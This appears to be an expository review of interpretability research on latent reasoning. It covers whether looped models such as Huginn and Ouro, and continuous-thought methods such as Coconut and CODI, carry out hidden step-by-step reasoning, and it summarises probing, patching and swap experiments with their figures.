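Huginn is a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, released in February 2025 by researchers in Tübingen, in Maryland and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its designers describe its loops as reasoning in latent space. If that means a chain of thought without words, intermediate results should appear inside the network in order, and later loops should depend on them. Several groups have looked for such a chain in Huginn, Ouro and similar models.

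### Eight layers and any number of loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide Huginn's eight layers into three parts. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers loops, and two final layers, called the coda, prepare the prediction:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text, P the first two layers, R the looped block, C the coda with the output layer, and r the number of loops. The first state, s₀, is random noise, and every loop receives the encoded text e. With 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

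Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. The number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, and the training loss covered only the prediction after the last loop. Training therefore did not reward correct intermediate results, whereas it did for the small models that learned to track a shuffle. Geiping and colleagues nevertheless write that Huginn "improves entirely by reasoning in its own latent space", and they hope this can include reasoning that is hard to put into words.

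The table shows Huginn's scores on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives 25%.

| Test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings of a passage) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

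Huginn's accuracy on SciQ was close to its peak after 8 loops, when its accuracy on MMLU was still no better than guessing. On the maths problems of GSM8K, where Huginn writes out its solutions, it solved none with one loop and about 42% with 32. Geiping and colleagues conclude that Huginn uses more latent reasoning on harder tasks.

A task could also need more loops to reach a more accurate state, even if it needs no more reasoning steps. In another experiment, Huginn stopped looping on each word once a further loop barely changed its prediction. It used 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The number of loops therefore does not simply follow the number of reasoning steps.

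Geiping and colleagues also trained an unlooped twin with the same number of weights. After 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 2.2% of GSM8K and Huginn 10.2%, but Huginn ran far more layers and so used more computation. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, so a rough control is a version of OLMo 2 of that size, trained on 800 billion tokens. OLMo 2 scored 59.5% on MMLU, almost twice Huginn's score, but 32.4% on GSM8K, slightly less than Huginn's 34.6% without a chat format. The two models trained on different text, but the pattern matches the controlled comparisons, in which looping helped more with maths and reasoning than with stored knowledge.

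### Looking for the 6 before the 7

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (July 2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside Huginn, using 2,000 arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. They used instructions and four worked examples to prompt the model to give only the final answer, so any intermediate step had to happen in the latent state. With 16 loops, Huginn got 19% of the questions right.

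They decoded the states with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first runs each state through Huginn's two coda layers, as the model does after its last loop. Both lenses rank every word in the vocabulary, with rank 1 for the highest-scoring word.

For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. A model that works step by step should raise the rank of 6 before that of 7. Lu and colleagues tracked both numbers on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, all with single-digit intermediate results and answers. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer mostly ranked above the intermediate result, and they found no clear sign of one step following the other. On most questions, the two numbers switched order around the sixth loop. This might mean that Huginn revises its answer using the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues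 did not explain the switch.

The readings also depended heavily on the layer. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output has an unusual format because it has to serve as input to both the next loop and the coda. A researcher who used only one lens on one layer could easily have concluded that Huginn's state contained no numbers.

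Lu and colleagues then tested Huginn on GSM8K without letting it write out its steps. It scored 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written steps it scored up to 38%. Loops raise Huginn's GSM8K score substantially only when it also writes out its steps, which suggests that they improve each written step but cannot replace the writing. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) proposes that loops play the same role in a looped coding model, refining the state behind each step while the written reasoning splits up the problem. That model did best with a single extra loop.

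Huginn also fails on some problems however long it runs. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports that, with no examples in the prompt, Huginn's accuracy on artificial multi-hop questions was 0.2% or less at every setting from 1 to 256 loops.

### Could the chain be there but unreadable?

Lu and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a hidden chain, and several limits of their test support this. Two short calculations may fit into the four layers of a single loop, and one reading per loop would then miss their order. Averaging over 67 questions can also obscure steps that happen at different loops on different questions. The comparison word was "the", which any digit should outrank once Huginn is predicting a number, so the early rise of the 6 is weak evidence that Huginn computed it. A digit with no role in the question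 would have been a better control.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that allows for changes of format between layers. They measured how small changes in a state affect a later state and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h_now

Multiplying the current state by J estimates its effect on the later state, which the output layer can then decode. In Huginn, the lens worked only over a distance of about two loops, so Wang and Reid fitted a separate version for each part of the run.

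With this lens they could read ideas that appeared nowhere in the prompt. When the larger Ouro model was asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, its states decoded to words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was the top reading by the second or third loop, and it stayed readable through all 16 loops. But when Huginn was asked for the boot-shaped country's currency before 2002, "Italy" hardly ever appeared, and the model wrongly answered that it was the euro. These individual examples show that a looped model can hold an unspoken intermediate idea, but not how often it does.

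Wang and Reid also tested whether Huginn stores an answer once it has found it. Partway through a run, they replaced the encoded text that every loop receives with the encoding of a prompt that differed in one word. They tried three pairs of prompts in both directions and several starting points. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the swap came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one was close to the top after about four.

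On these prompts, Huginn behaves like the parity model that recounts the whole row in every loop. It needs only about four loops to find an answer, and the remaining loops mostly recompute it. This is stronger evidence against a long hidden chain of thought than the failed readings, but the prompts were simple, and Huginn might use its loops differently on a problem with many steps.

Ouro also rebuilds its answers in later loops. Wang and Reid swapped one concept in its state for another, such as one country for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they kept the new concept in place from the second loop to the fourth, but in only 21% when they inserted it in the second loop alone. In the failed trials, the new answer was prominent at the end of the second loop, but the original answer then returned. Later loops evidently use the question again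 as well as the state they receive.

A similar swap of the intermediate idea in two-hop questions succeeded in only 5 of 90 trials on Huginn. But Huginn answered only 28% of such questions correctly without the swap, so the failures are weak evidence about its mechanism. The lens also responds only to information that affects the next word, so it would miss an intermediate result that the model holds for later use.

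### States that settle into a cycle

If Huginn finds some answers in a few loops, the later loops may add little. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how the states of four models change over many loops. The models were Huginn, the smaller Ouro, the 770-million-weight Parcae, and a "retrofitted" version of Meta's ordinary model Llama, in which other researchers had turned the middle layers into a loop through further training.

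When a looped block reaches a fixed point, the layers inside it still change the state. Suppose layer A halves a number and layer B adds 1. If the number entering A is 2, it becomes 1 after A and 2 again after B. Each layer then receives the same input in every loop, and the state repeats the same cycle. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. They prove that if the whole block has a fixed point, the state after each layer has one too, and that attention patterns must settle when the state does.

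On 256 GSM8K problems, Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting for all 128 loops. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) also found that successive loops in Huginn change less and less as they approach a fixed point. The three models that settled receive the encoded text again in every loop, but Ouro does not. In untrained networks, every design was unstable without this repeated input, but adding it did not stabilise a network with Ouro's arrangement of layers.

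Geiping and colleagues had reported that some of Huginn's states circled in "orbits", for example at the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and that others drifted steadily in one direction. They suggested that the model could use the orbits to help with arithmetic and the drift to count loops. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour at only 0.02% of the tokens in GSM8K, and at 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots. These rates depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye, but movements this rare cannot account for Huginn's general performance.

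Huginn's states almost always settle, so going from 32 to 64 loops adds 128 layers to its effective depth but few if any new steps. This fits the scores, which hardly change after 16 loops. A hidden chain of thought could still have formed before the states settled, as one did in the small shuffle-tracking models.

### The same stages in every loop

Blayney and colleagues also compared each loop's computation with an ordinary model's. Other researchers had divided an ordinary model's layers into three stages. Early layers mostly mix information between words, middle layers build a useful summary of the text, and late layers refine the prediction of the next word.

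To follow the first stage, Blayney and colleagues used a mixing score, which measures how widely attention is spread:

M = 1/(T − 1) · Σᵢ H(Aᵢ) / log i

T is the number of tokens, the sum runs from the second token to the last, and H(Aᵢ) is the entropy of token i's attention over itself and the tokens before it. If the fourth token attends equally to all four tokens, its term is 1. If it attends equally to two of them, the term is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and if it attends to only one, the term is 0.

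In Ouro, the score rose and fell within every loop much as it does over the whole depth of an ordinary Llama model. The pattern in Parcae's loops resembled that of a version trained with a single loop. The retrofitted Llama repeated the original model's middle stages and kept the first and last outside the loop. Only Huginn's pattern matched no ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues examined, which they attribute to the way Huginn rescales its state at every layer. Probes for the right answers to science questions did become more accurate over Huginn's first ten or so loops before levelling off.

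These results suggest that an extra loop is often more like repeating the whole process than taking the next step in a chain of thought. They are not conclusive, because the score measures how widely a model attends, not what it computes. The running parity model, for example, performs the same operation in every loop but gets a new intermediate result each time. Repeated stages would be evidence against a chain of thought only if the state's content had also stopped changing.

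Stability affects what happens beyond the trained number of loops. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with a fixed factor ρ that sets how much of the old state carries over into the next loop. With ρ = 0.25, the stages and the quality of text prediction stayed constant well beyond the 16 loops of training, whereas with ρ = 1 the stages drifted and the predictions got worse. A stable model avoids overthinking, but its steady performance doesn't show that it reasons further in the extra loops. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

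### What ordinary models do with their later layers

Ordinary models may not use their depth for long chains of steps either. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot. Skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction but had little effect on what later layers did, and almost none on later words. The second half seems to refine the prediction of the next word without producing results that other layers build on.

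They then tested whether harder problems use later layers, with a depth score:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on the processing of later words. If three layers have effects of 1, 2 and 1, then d = (1 + 4 + 3)/4 = 2. The score should rise if longer problems need later layers, but it stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of a maths benchmark and across questions with different numbers of hops. However, Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples per level.

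Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a large Qwen model from those of a small one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the large model appears to spread a similar computation over more layers rather than add new kinds of computation.

If each loop of a looped model repeats these stages, it may also repeat the refinement. Csordás and colleagues point out that whether looping helps depends on why models are insensitive to a problem's difficulty. If the cause is training on ordinary text, a looped model trained the same way will have the same weakness, but if the cause is having separate layers, sharing them could help.

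Their small experiment suggests that both matter. They trained an ordinary transformer and MoEUT, a model that shares its layers, from scratch on maths problems. MoEUT used more of its depth, and used it more flexibly, on the four examples they inspected. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 36% and the ordinary model 41% when both had learned to predict the questions as well as the answers. When they had learned to predict only the answers, MoEUT scored 63% and the ordinary model 48%.

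### Re-ranking plausible words

In *Learning from Recurrence* (November 2026), Chen, Elsdon and Goksen examined how extra loops change a model's prediction of the next word. They turned four middle layers of OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary 16-layer model, into a loop and trained the model further with an average of four loops. They then decoded its prediction after each loop as it generated text. The top word stayed the same through all four loops at 95.6% of positions. Where it changed, the final choice was already among the first loop's top five in 99.4% of cases.

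Yet the model's GSM8K score rose from 40.9% with one loop to 56.2% with four. Small changes can have this effect because they accumulate. If the top word changes at 4.4% of positions, a 100-word solution averages about four changes, and each one alters the text that the model continues from. If the changes were independent, about 1% of such solutions would have no changes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that extra loops mainly refine preferences among plausible words. This describes the output accurately, but it does not rule out new computation. Suppose the next word must be the result of a sum, and several numbers are among the model's top five candidates. Choosing the right one may require the model to do the whole sum. Testing this would require examining the loops at those positions alone, rather than averaging over all words.

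Their training experiment is more informative about the benefit of depth. They trained the looped block, using a single loop, on solutions that the model had written with four. This raised the one-loop score to 48.5%, recovering half of the original gain from four loops. Training on solutions written with one loop lowered the score to 38.1%, so practice on maths text alone does not explain the improvement. As with HRM on ARC, training can build part of the extra loops' benefit into the weights. Extra loops still helped the retrained model, which reached 62.7% with four.

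The re-ranking result may not apply to Huginn. With a single loop, the retrofitted model already runs all 16 of its original layers. Huginn with one loop is an eight-layer network, and it solved no GSM8K problems in Chen and colleagues' tests. *LoopSkim* (2026) also found that Huginn's early readings agree with its final predictions less often than those of retrofitted models do. Huginn's first loops must therefore do much more than reorder a good list of candidates.

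### An answer readable before the model gives it

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for the right answers in the states of a model that was still getting the questions wrong. The model had 30 million weights and a looped block of four layers. It learned to follow chains of relations between invented entities, with 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir used probes to try to read the right answer from the model's state just before it responded.

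When the questions looked like English sentences, the probe was right 5.6% of the time. Guessing would give 2.5%, but a baseline that accounts for how common each answer is gives 4.8%. The reported significance test compares the probe with shuffled labels, which averaged 2.9%, so it does not show that the probe beat the 4.8% baseline. The evidence is better for questions written in symbols, where the probe scored 10.2% and both that baseline and an untrained model scored 4.6%. Even there the signal is weak, and a state that recorded only the last relation in the chain might give the same result if some relations lead to certain answers more often.

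The model's behaviour also suggests hidden progress. On the English-like questions, it needed 13,055 passes through the training data to learn three-hop chains, and in that time it never got more than 3 of 40 new four-hop questions right. Once four-hop questions were added to its training, it exceeded 95% accuracy after eight passes. The model may have learned a procedure during the long training that it could then extend by one hop, but Lam-Muir does not draw this conclusion, since we can't tell from the scores alone why the last stage was so quick.

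Probing the model throughout its training could not settle this either, because the probes used only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly. Questions dropped out as the model learned them, so a change in the probe's accuracy could reflect which questions remained rather than a change in the model's states. Lam-Muir proposes swapping intermediate results between questions, but has not yet reported a result for this model. Liang and colleagues' small looped model passed that test.

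## Coconut and CODI: do continuous thoughts do the reasoning

Coconut and CODI train ordinary language models to reason without writing out the steps. Both replace the written chain of thought with continuous thoughts, which are latent states that the model feeds back to itself as if they were the next words. On grade-school maths, models trained with either method score well above models that answer immediately. The methods' designers could also read what looked like reasoning steps in the continuous thoughts, but later experiments found the same signs in models that cannot reason in the proposed way.

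### From written steps to continuous thoughts

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Where an ordinary model would turn its final latent state into a word, Coconut feeds the state itself back in:

input at step t + 1 = hₜ

Here hₜ is the final layer's state at step t. Each thought adds one pass through all the layers, so six thoughts give GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, an effective depth of up to 84 layers.

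Training begins with ordinary written solutions. In stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, with one or two thoughts per step, and the training loss covers only the remaining text. By the last stage, only the answer is left. The loss trains the thoughts to help the model predict the rest of the solution, but doesn't specify what they should contain.

CODI has no stages. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one network in two roles at the same time. As the teacher, it learns to write out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The loss has three parts:

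L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_match

L_match = (1/M) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

The first two parts measure errors in each role's text, and α, β and γ set the weight of each part. L_match compares the two roles' states in each of the M layers, at the colon in "The answer is:". The student's state just before the answer must therefore resemble the state that the written steps would have produced. Without this term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

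Shen and colleagues also leave the last written step out of the teacher's solutions, because the teacher could copy the answer from it. When they kept that step, accuracy fell to 31.7%. The full method scored nearly as high as a GPT-2 that writes out its steps (44.1%) and far higher than one that answers immediately (19.1%).

### The first evidence for reasoning

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic questions about invented words. One question gives many statements, including "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The statements form a graph, and the model has to find which of the two words can be reached from Tom.

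To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next word. In a question about Alex, "lempus" was the most likely of four words after one thought, at 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" was the most likely, at 0.87. Alex is linked to "rorpus" through "grimpus", not through "lempus", so a model that committed to the most likely word at each step would have missed "rorpus". Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several words after one thought and more concentrated after two.

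Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which looks at everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on. A continuous thought could hold several candidate paths at once, while a written step has to pick one. But a model that is unsure which word comes next would also spread its probabilities, even if it weren't following any of the paths.

Their own controls already suggested that the thoughts were not the main cause of the high scores on ProsQA.

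| Training of GPT-2 | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's stages, pause tokens in place of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's stages, nothing in place of the steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |

On ProsQA, gradually removing the written reasoning steps during training raised accuracy from 76.7% to 95.5% without any continuous thoughts. Most of the benefit therefore came from training, as it did with HRM's outer loops on ARC. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by 10 points under the same training, so feeding the hidden state back into the model seems to help with arithmetic.

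The evidence for CODI came from decoding its thoughts with the logit lens. On one problem, every other thought decoded to an intermediate result (20, then 7, then 27), and the model then gave the answer, 9. The thoughts in between decoded to nothing meaningful. The decoded words matched the written solution 97.1% of the time on problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% with two, and 75.0% with three.

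Shen and colleagues counted only problems that CODI had answered correctly, accepted a match anywhere in the top five words, and did not decode a comparison model. But they checked whether the readable numbers explain CODI's score. A GPT-2 model trained to write out only such numbers scored 34.0%, and one that also wrote the operators scored 35.7%, both below CODI's 43.7%. The thoughts evidently contain more than the logit lens shows.

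### The same patterns in the controls

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for both patterns in models that lack the proposed mechanism. They trained GPT-2 with Coconut and with CODI, and added two main controls. The pause-token control has Coconut's format and training stages, but each thought position receives a learned input that is the same for every question, so no state passes from the end of one thought to the start of the next.

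The other control keeps Coconut's feedback but mixes its training stages. At each training step, the example has a 30% chance of coming from a stage other than the scheduled one. If the search pattern comes from feeding the state back, this mixed-stage model should show it and the pause-token model should not.

The table shows how the models rated the candidate words at increasing distances from the start. Uncertainty is 1 when the probability is spread evenly over the candidates and 0 when one candidate has all of it.

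| Model | Top candidate correct, thought 1 | Top candidate correct, thought 4 | Uncertainty, thought 1 | Uncertainty, thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1% | 92.9% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Pause tokens | 64.9% | 97.3% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 90.7% | 70.9% | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CODI | 64.4% | 78.6% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The pause-token model has no feedback, yet it shows the supposed sign of breadth-first search at least as clearly as Coconut. The mixed-stage model has feedback, but its top candidate becomes less accurate with depth. The pattern therefore follows the training schedule rather than the feedback. Interpreting the pattern as parallel search is also questionable because, after the first thought, the candidates together received less than 1% of the probability in both Coconut and the pause-token model. The apparent parallel paths reflect only how that small share was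 divided.

Aswal and colleagues decoded the thoughts on GSM8K and counted how many gave any intermediate result from the written solution. The rate was 41.5% for CODI, 45.4% for Coconut and 62.1% for pause tokens, although the pause-token model solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI. An ordinary GPT-2 trained on written steps reached 28.2% when given thought positions, which were absent from its training.

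This comparison is somewhat unfair to CODI, because half of its thoughts decode to filler. At the positions where CODI produces numbers, its rate is 70% to 75%, higher than the pause-token model's at any position. Aswal and colleagues also found that the third thought rarely matched the third written step, and the fifth rarely matched the fifth, which they take as evidence that the thoughts are not an ordered scratchpad. But a model that uses two thoughts for each step would fail this test even if its results came in order.

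The same experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, shows more clearly that readable thoughts don't always accompany better performance. Intermediate results were readable in 72.5% of Coconut's thoughts. The mixed-stage model's rate was 9.0%, lower than Llama's before any of this training, yet it solved 51.7% of the problems and Coconut solved 33.2%. CODI's regular alternation between numbers and filler also disappeared on Llama.

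### Accuracy without the thoughts

The HRM results had already shown that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can decode from its states, so Aswal and colleagues also intervened, first by removing all the continuous thoughts from the trained GPT-2 models.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
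| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut does not need its thoughts to answer the graph questions, but without them its accuracy on arithmetic falls by 28 points, to 7.7%. That drop overstates what the thoughts contribute, because 7.7% is less than half of what Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained on answers alone. A model that has always had thoughts before its answer may do badly without them because it was not trained on such input. The pause-token control gives a better estimate of what the feedback adds, about 9 points in these experiments and 10 in Hao and colleagues' own.

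A large drop in accuracy does not indicate a chain of steps either. On Llama, removing the thoughts lowered arithmetic accuracy by 23 points for the pause-token model and 21 for Coconut, even though pause tokens cannot pass a result from one thought to the next the way Coconut can.

The mixed-stage model did better without its thoughts. Its training had continued to include written solutions, so it may have gone back to writing out its steps. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained only on written steps.

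### Tracing an answer back to the thoughts

To test the thoughts while they were in place, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a question, then on another question with a different answer (the corrupted run), and then on the second question again with some of the first run's states restored. The score for restoring a set of states s is

IE(s) = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

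KL measures how far a run's probabilities for the words of the answer are from those of the original run:

KL = Σ P(original) · log(P(original) / P(run))

The sum is over the vocabulary, and the result is averaged over the positions in the answer. The score is 1 if the patched run gives exactly the original probabilities (so its KL is 0), 0 if restoring the states changes nothing, and negative if restoring them makes the match worse.

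For Coconut on graph questions, restoring all the question's positions lowered the KL from 15.3 in the corrupted run to 1.6, a score of 1 − 1.6/15.3, or about 0.90. Restoring the thoughts scored about zero, so the model was answering from the question. On arithmetic, restoring the question lowered the KL only from 10.2 to 4.9, a score of 0.52. Restoring all the thoughts together scored higher than restoring the question in Coconut, CODI and the mixed-stage model. In those models, the thoughts could steer the output toward the first question's answer even when the input text was the second question.

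Restoring every thought at once can't show whether they form a chain, because the last one might already contain the answer. The result also depended on the model. On Llama, restoring CODI's thoughts still recovered much of the original output, but restoring Coconut's recovered very little, even though removing them had lowered its score by 21 points.

### Influence by degrees

Researchers often ask whether a model uses its thoughts or bypasses them. Aswal and colleagues argue that influence is a matter of degree, and they looked for the part of each thought that carries it. For many questions, they calculated the gradient of the error with respect to a thought, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the answer most. They kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of the total variation in these gradients, and then changed a thought h along them:

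h ← h + (α − 1)·BBᵀh

The columns of B are the chosen directions, and BBᵀh is the part of the thought that lies along them. Setting α to 0 deletes that part, and setting α to 10 makes it ten times as large.

GPT-2's states have 768 dimensions. Coconut had about 12 influential directions on graph questions and 127 on arithmetic, while CODI had about 33 on graph questions and 36 on arithmetic. On arithmetic, deleting these directions lowered every model's accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

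On graph questions, deleting the directions had no effect, but enlarging them did. In the Llama version of Coconut, making the thought ten times as large along a single direction out of 2,048 changed the answer in 93% of cases, while the same change along a random direction never did. The thoughts can therefore affect the answers to graph questions. But they may never get that large along that direction in ordinary use, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model would respond to than of how it usually finds its answers.

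The thoughts also hardly change from one to the next on graph questions. In GPT-2, predicting that each Coconut thought would be a copy of the previous one accounted for 99% of the variation. The small part along the influential directions changed more, but a search that reaches new words with every thought should change the thoughts more than this. On arithmetic, the same prediction was worse than always guessing the average.

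### When there is a second route

If accuracy stays the same after a part is removed, the part may have contributed nothing, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. Suppose the continuous thoughts and a direct reading of the question each add 3 points to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Removing the thoughts reduces the lead from 6 points to 3, so the model still answers correctly even though the thoughts supplied half the lead. Replacing them with thoughts that favour the wrong answer by 3 points would reduce the lead to zero.

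Later layers can also compensate by taking over work they do not normally do. Aswal and colleagues cite both kinds of redundancy as reasons not to conclude from removal alone that a model ignores its thoughts. Coconut's 97.8% shows that the thoughts are unnecessary for the graph questions, but they may still have played a part when they were present.

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) identified one possible second route to the answer in ProsQA. Because of how the puzzles are generated, fewer statements tend to lead directly to the right candidate than to the wrong one. In the question about Tom, a model could count the statements that end in "is a lempus" and in "is a scrompus" and choose the rarer word without searching. When Cheng and Zhang changed these counts but kept the right answer the same, accuracy changed sharply in small models that answered at once or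 used pause tokens. GPT-2 may have learned the same shortcut, which would explain why it doesn't need its continuous thoughts.

### Swapping and blanking thoughts

Giving a model the wrong thoughts can reveal more than giving it none, as with HRM's states. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between MMLU questions in four language models of 7 to 8 billion weights each. For comparison, they also swapped written steps.

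| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Continuous thoughts: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

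Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous thoughts are placeholders and that the underlying model does the reasoning. The swaps show that these models answer MMLU questions without much help from their thoughts. But the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles like ProsQA, while MMLU depends heavily on stored knowledge. The thoughts may have held nothing useful for MMLU questions, and might matter more on the puzzles the models were trained on. The swaps still changed up to 23% of the MMLU answers, so the thoughts had some effect.

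The other experiment pushed continuous thoughts and written steps along a direction associated with harmless requests, then checked whether the model's response to a harmful request changed. For Llama 3, the response changed in 50% of cases with written steps and 5% with continuous thoughts. For Qwen, the rates were close, at 11.9% and 9.6%. Because the direction relates to harmfulness rather than reasoning steps, the test provides little evidence about how the model solves problems.

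Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, interpret similar numbers more favourably. In their Coconut-style model, removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of the answers, and inserting another question's thoughts changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for another question's written steps. Small edits to an early thought, calculated to favour the correct answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. Chang and colleagues conclude that early thoughts are "causal hubs" that encode a plan. The edits show that changing a thought can change the answer, but an edit designed to make a given answer more likely can work even if the thought normally carries no plan. If the model followed a plan in its thoughts, inserting another question's thoughts would probably have changed more than 2.5% of the answers.

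In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six thoughts to zero at a time in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect depended on which thought they zeroed and often peaked in the middle of the sequence, so the six thoughts are not interchangeable units of extra computation.

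Li and colleagues blanked each continuous thought and measured how much this changed the answer probabilities decoded at a later thought. In the same test on written solutions, each step mostly influenced the next one. Continuous thoughts often influenced later ones without going through those in between, and in Coconut the early thoughts tended to influence the last one directly. This is possible because each thought can attend to all earlier ones. The skipping is evidence against a simple chain in which every thought does one step and passes the result to the next, but a calculation with several branches could produce the same pattern.

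Li and colleagues also stopped the models early and counted a problem as solved once any thought so far had given the right answer. The count levelled off within a few thoughts on commonsense questions and kept rising up to the sixth thought on GSM8K. The count can never fall under this definition, so answers that changed at random would also make it rise.

### Swapping a link in the graph

Cheng and Zhang found much better evidence of step-by-step search in September 2026. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on 400,000 puzzles like those in ProsQA, in which the answer was three to six links away, and tested them on puzzles with seven to twelve links. Their two designs with continuous thoughts were trained without written steps, and both did better on the longer puzzles than models that used pause tokens, wrote out their steps or answered immediately.

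The main experiment changed one link at a chosen depth. Suppose a puzzle has two chains:

r → a → b → c → A

s → d → e → f → B

The question asks whether r leads to A or B, and the answer is A. Swapping the ends of the third links gives b → f and e → c, so r now leads to B. Each word still appears as often as before, which rules out shortcuts based on counting. Cheng and Zhang ran the model on both versions, moved one thought from the changed version into the original, and let the model compute the remaining thoughts with the original links.

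If the model searches from r one link at a time, the result depends on when the thought is moved. After two links, the search has reached b in both versions, so the model should still answer A. After three links, the search in the changed version has reached f. The original links lead from f to B, so the model should answer B. An exchange deeper in the chain should change the answer only when a later thought is moved. If the model instead recomputed its answer from the question at every step, moving the thought would have no effect.

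The results depended on the design.

| Design | Input at each thinking position | What the answer can draw on | Does the effect of a swap move later with depth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-token | The same learned input every time | The question and the thinking positions | No |
| Full-latent | The previous state | The question and the thoughts | Less clearly |
| Bottleneck-latent | The previous state | The six thoughts only | Yes, clearly |

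The bottlenecked model can access the question while it produces its thoughts but not when it answers, so all the information for the answer has to pass through the thoughts. On eight-link puzzles with the fourth link exchanged, moving a thought at the most effective point raised the share of switched answers by 69.9 percentage points. The pause-token result is less informative as a control because that model never feeds a state from one position into the next, so it has no comparable thought to move.

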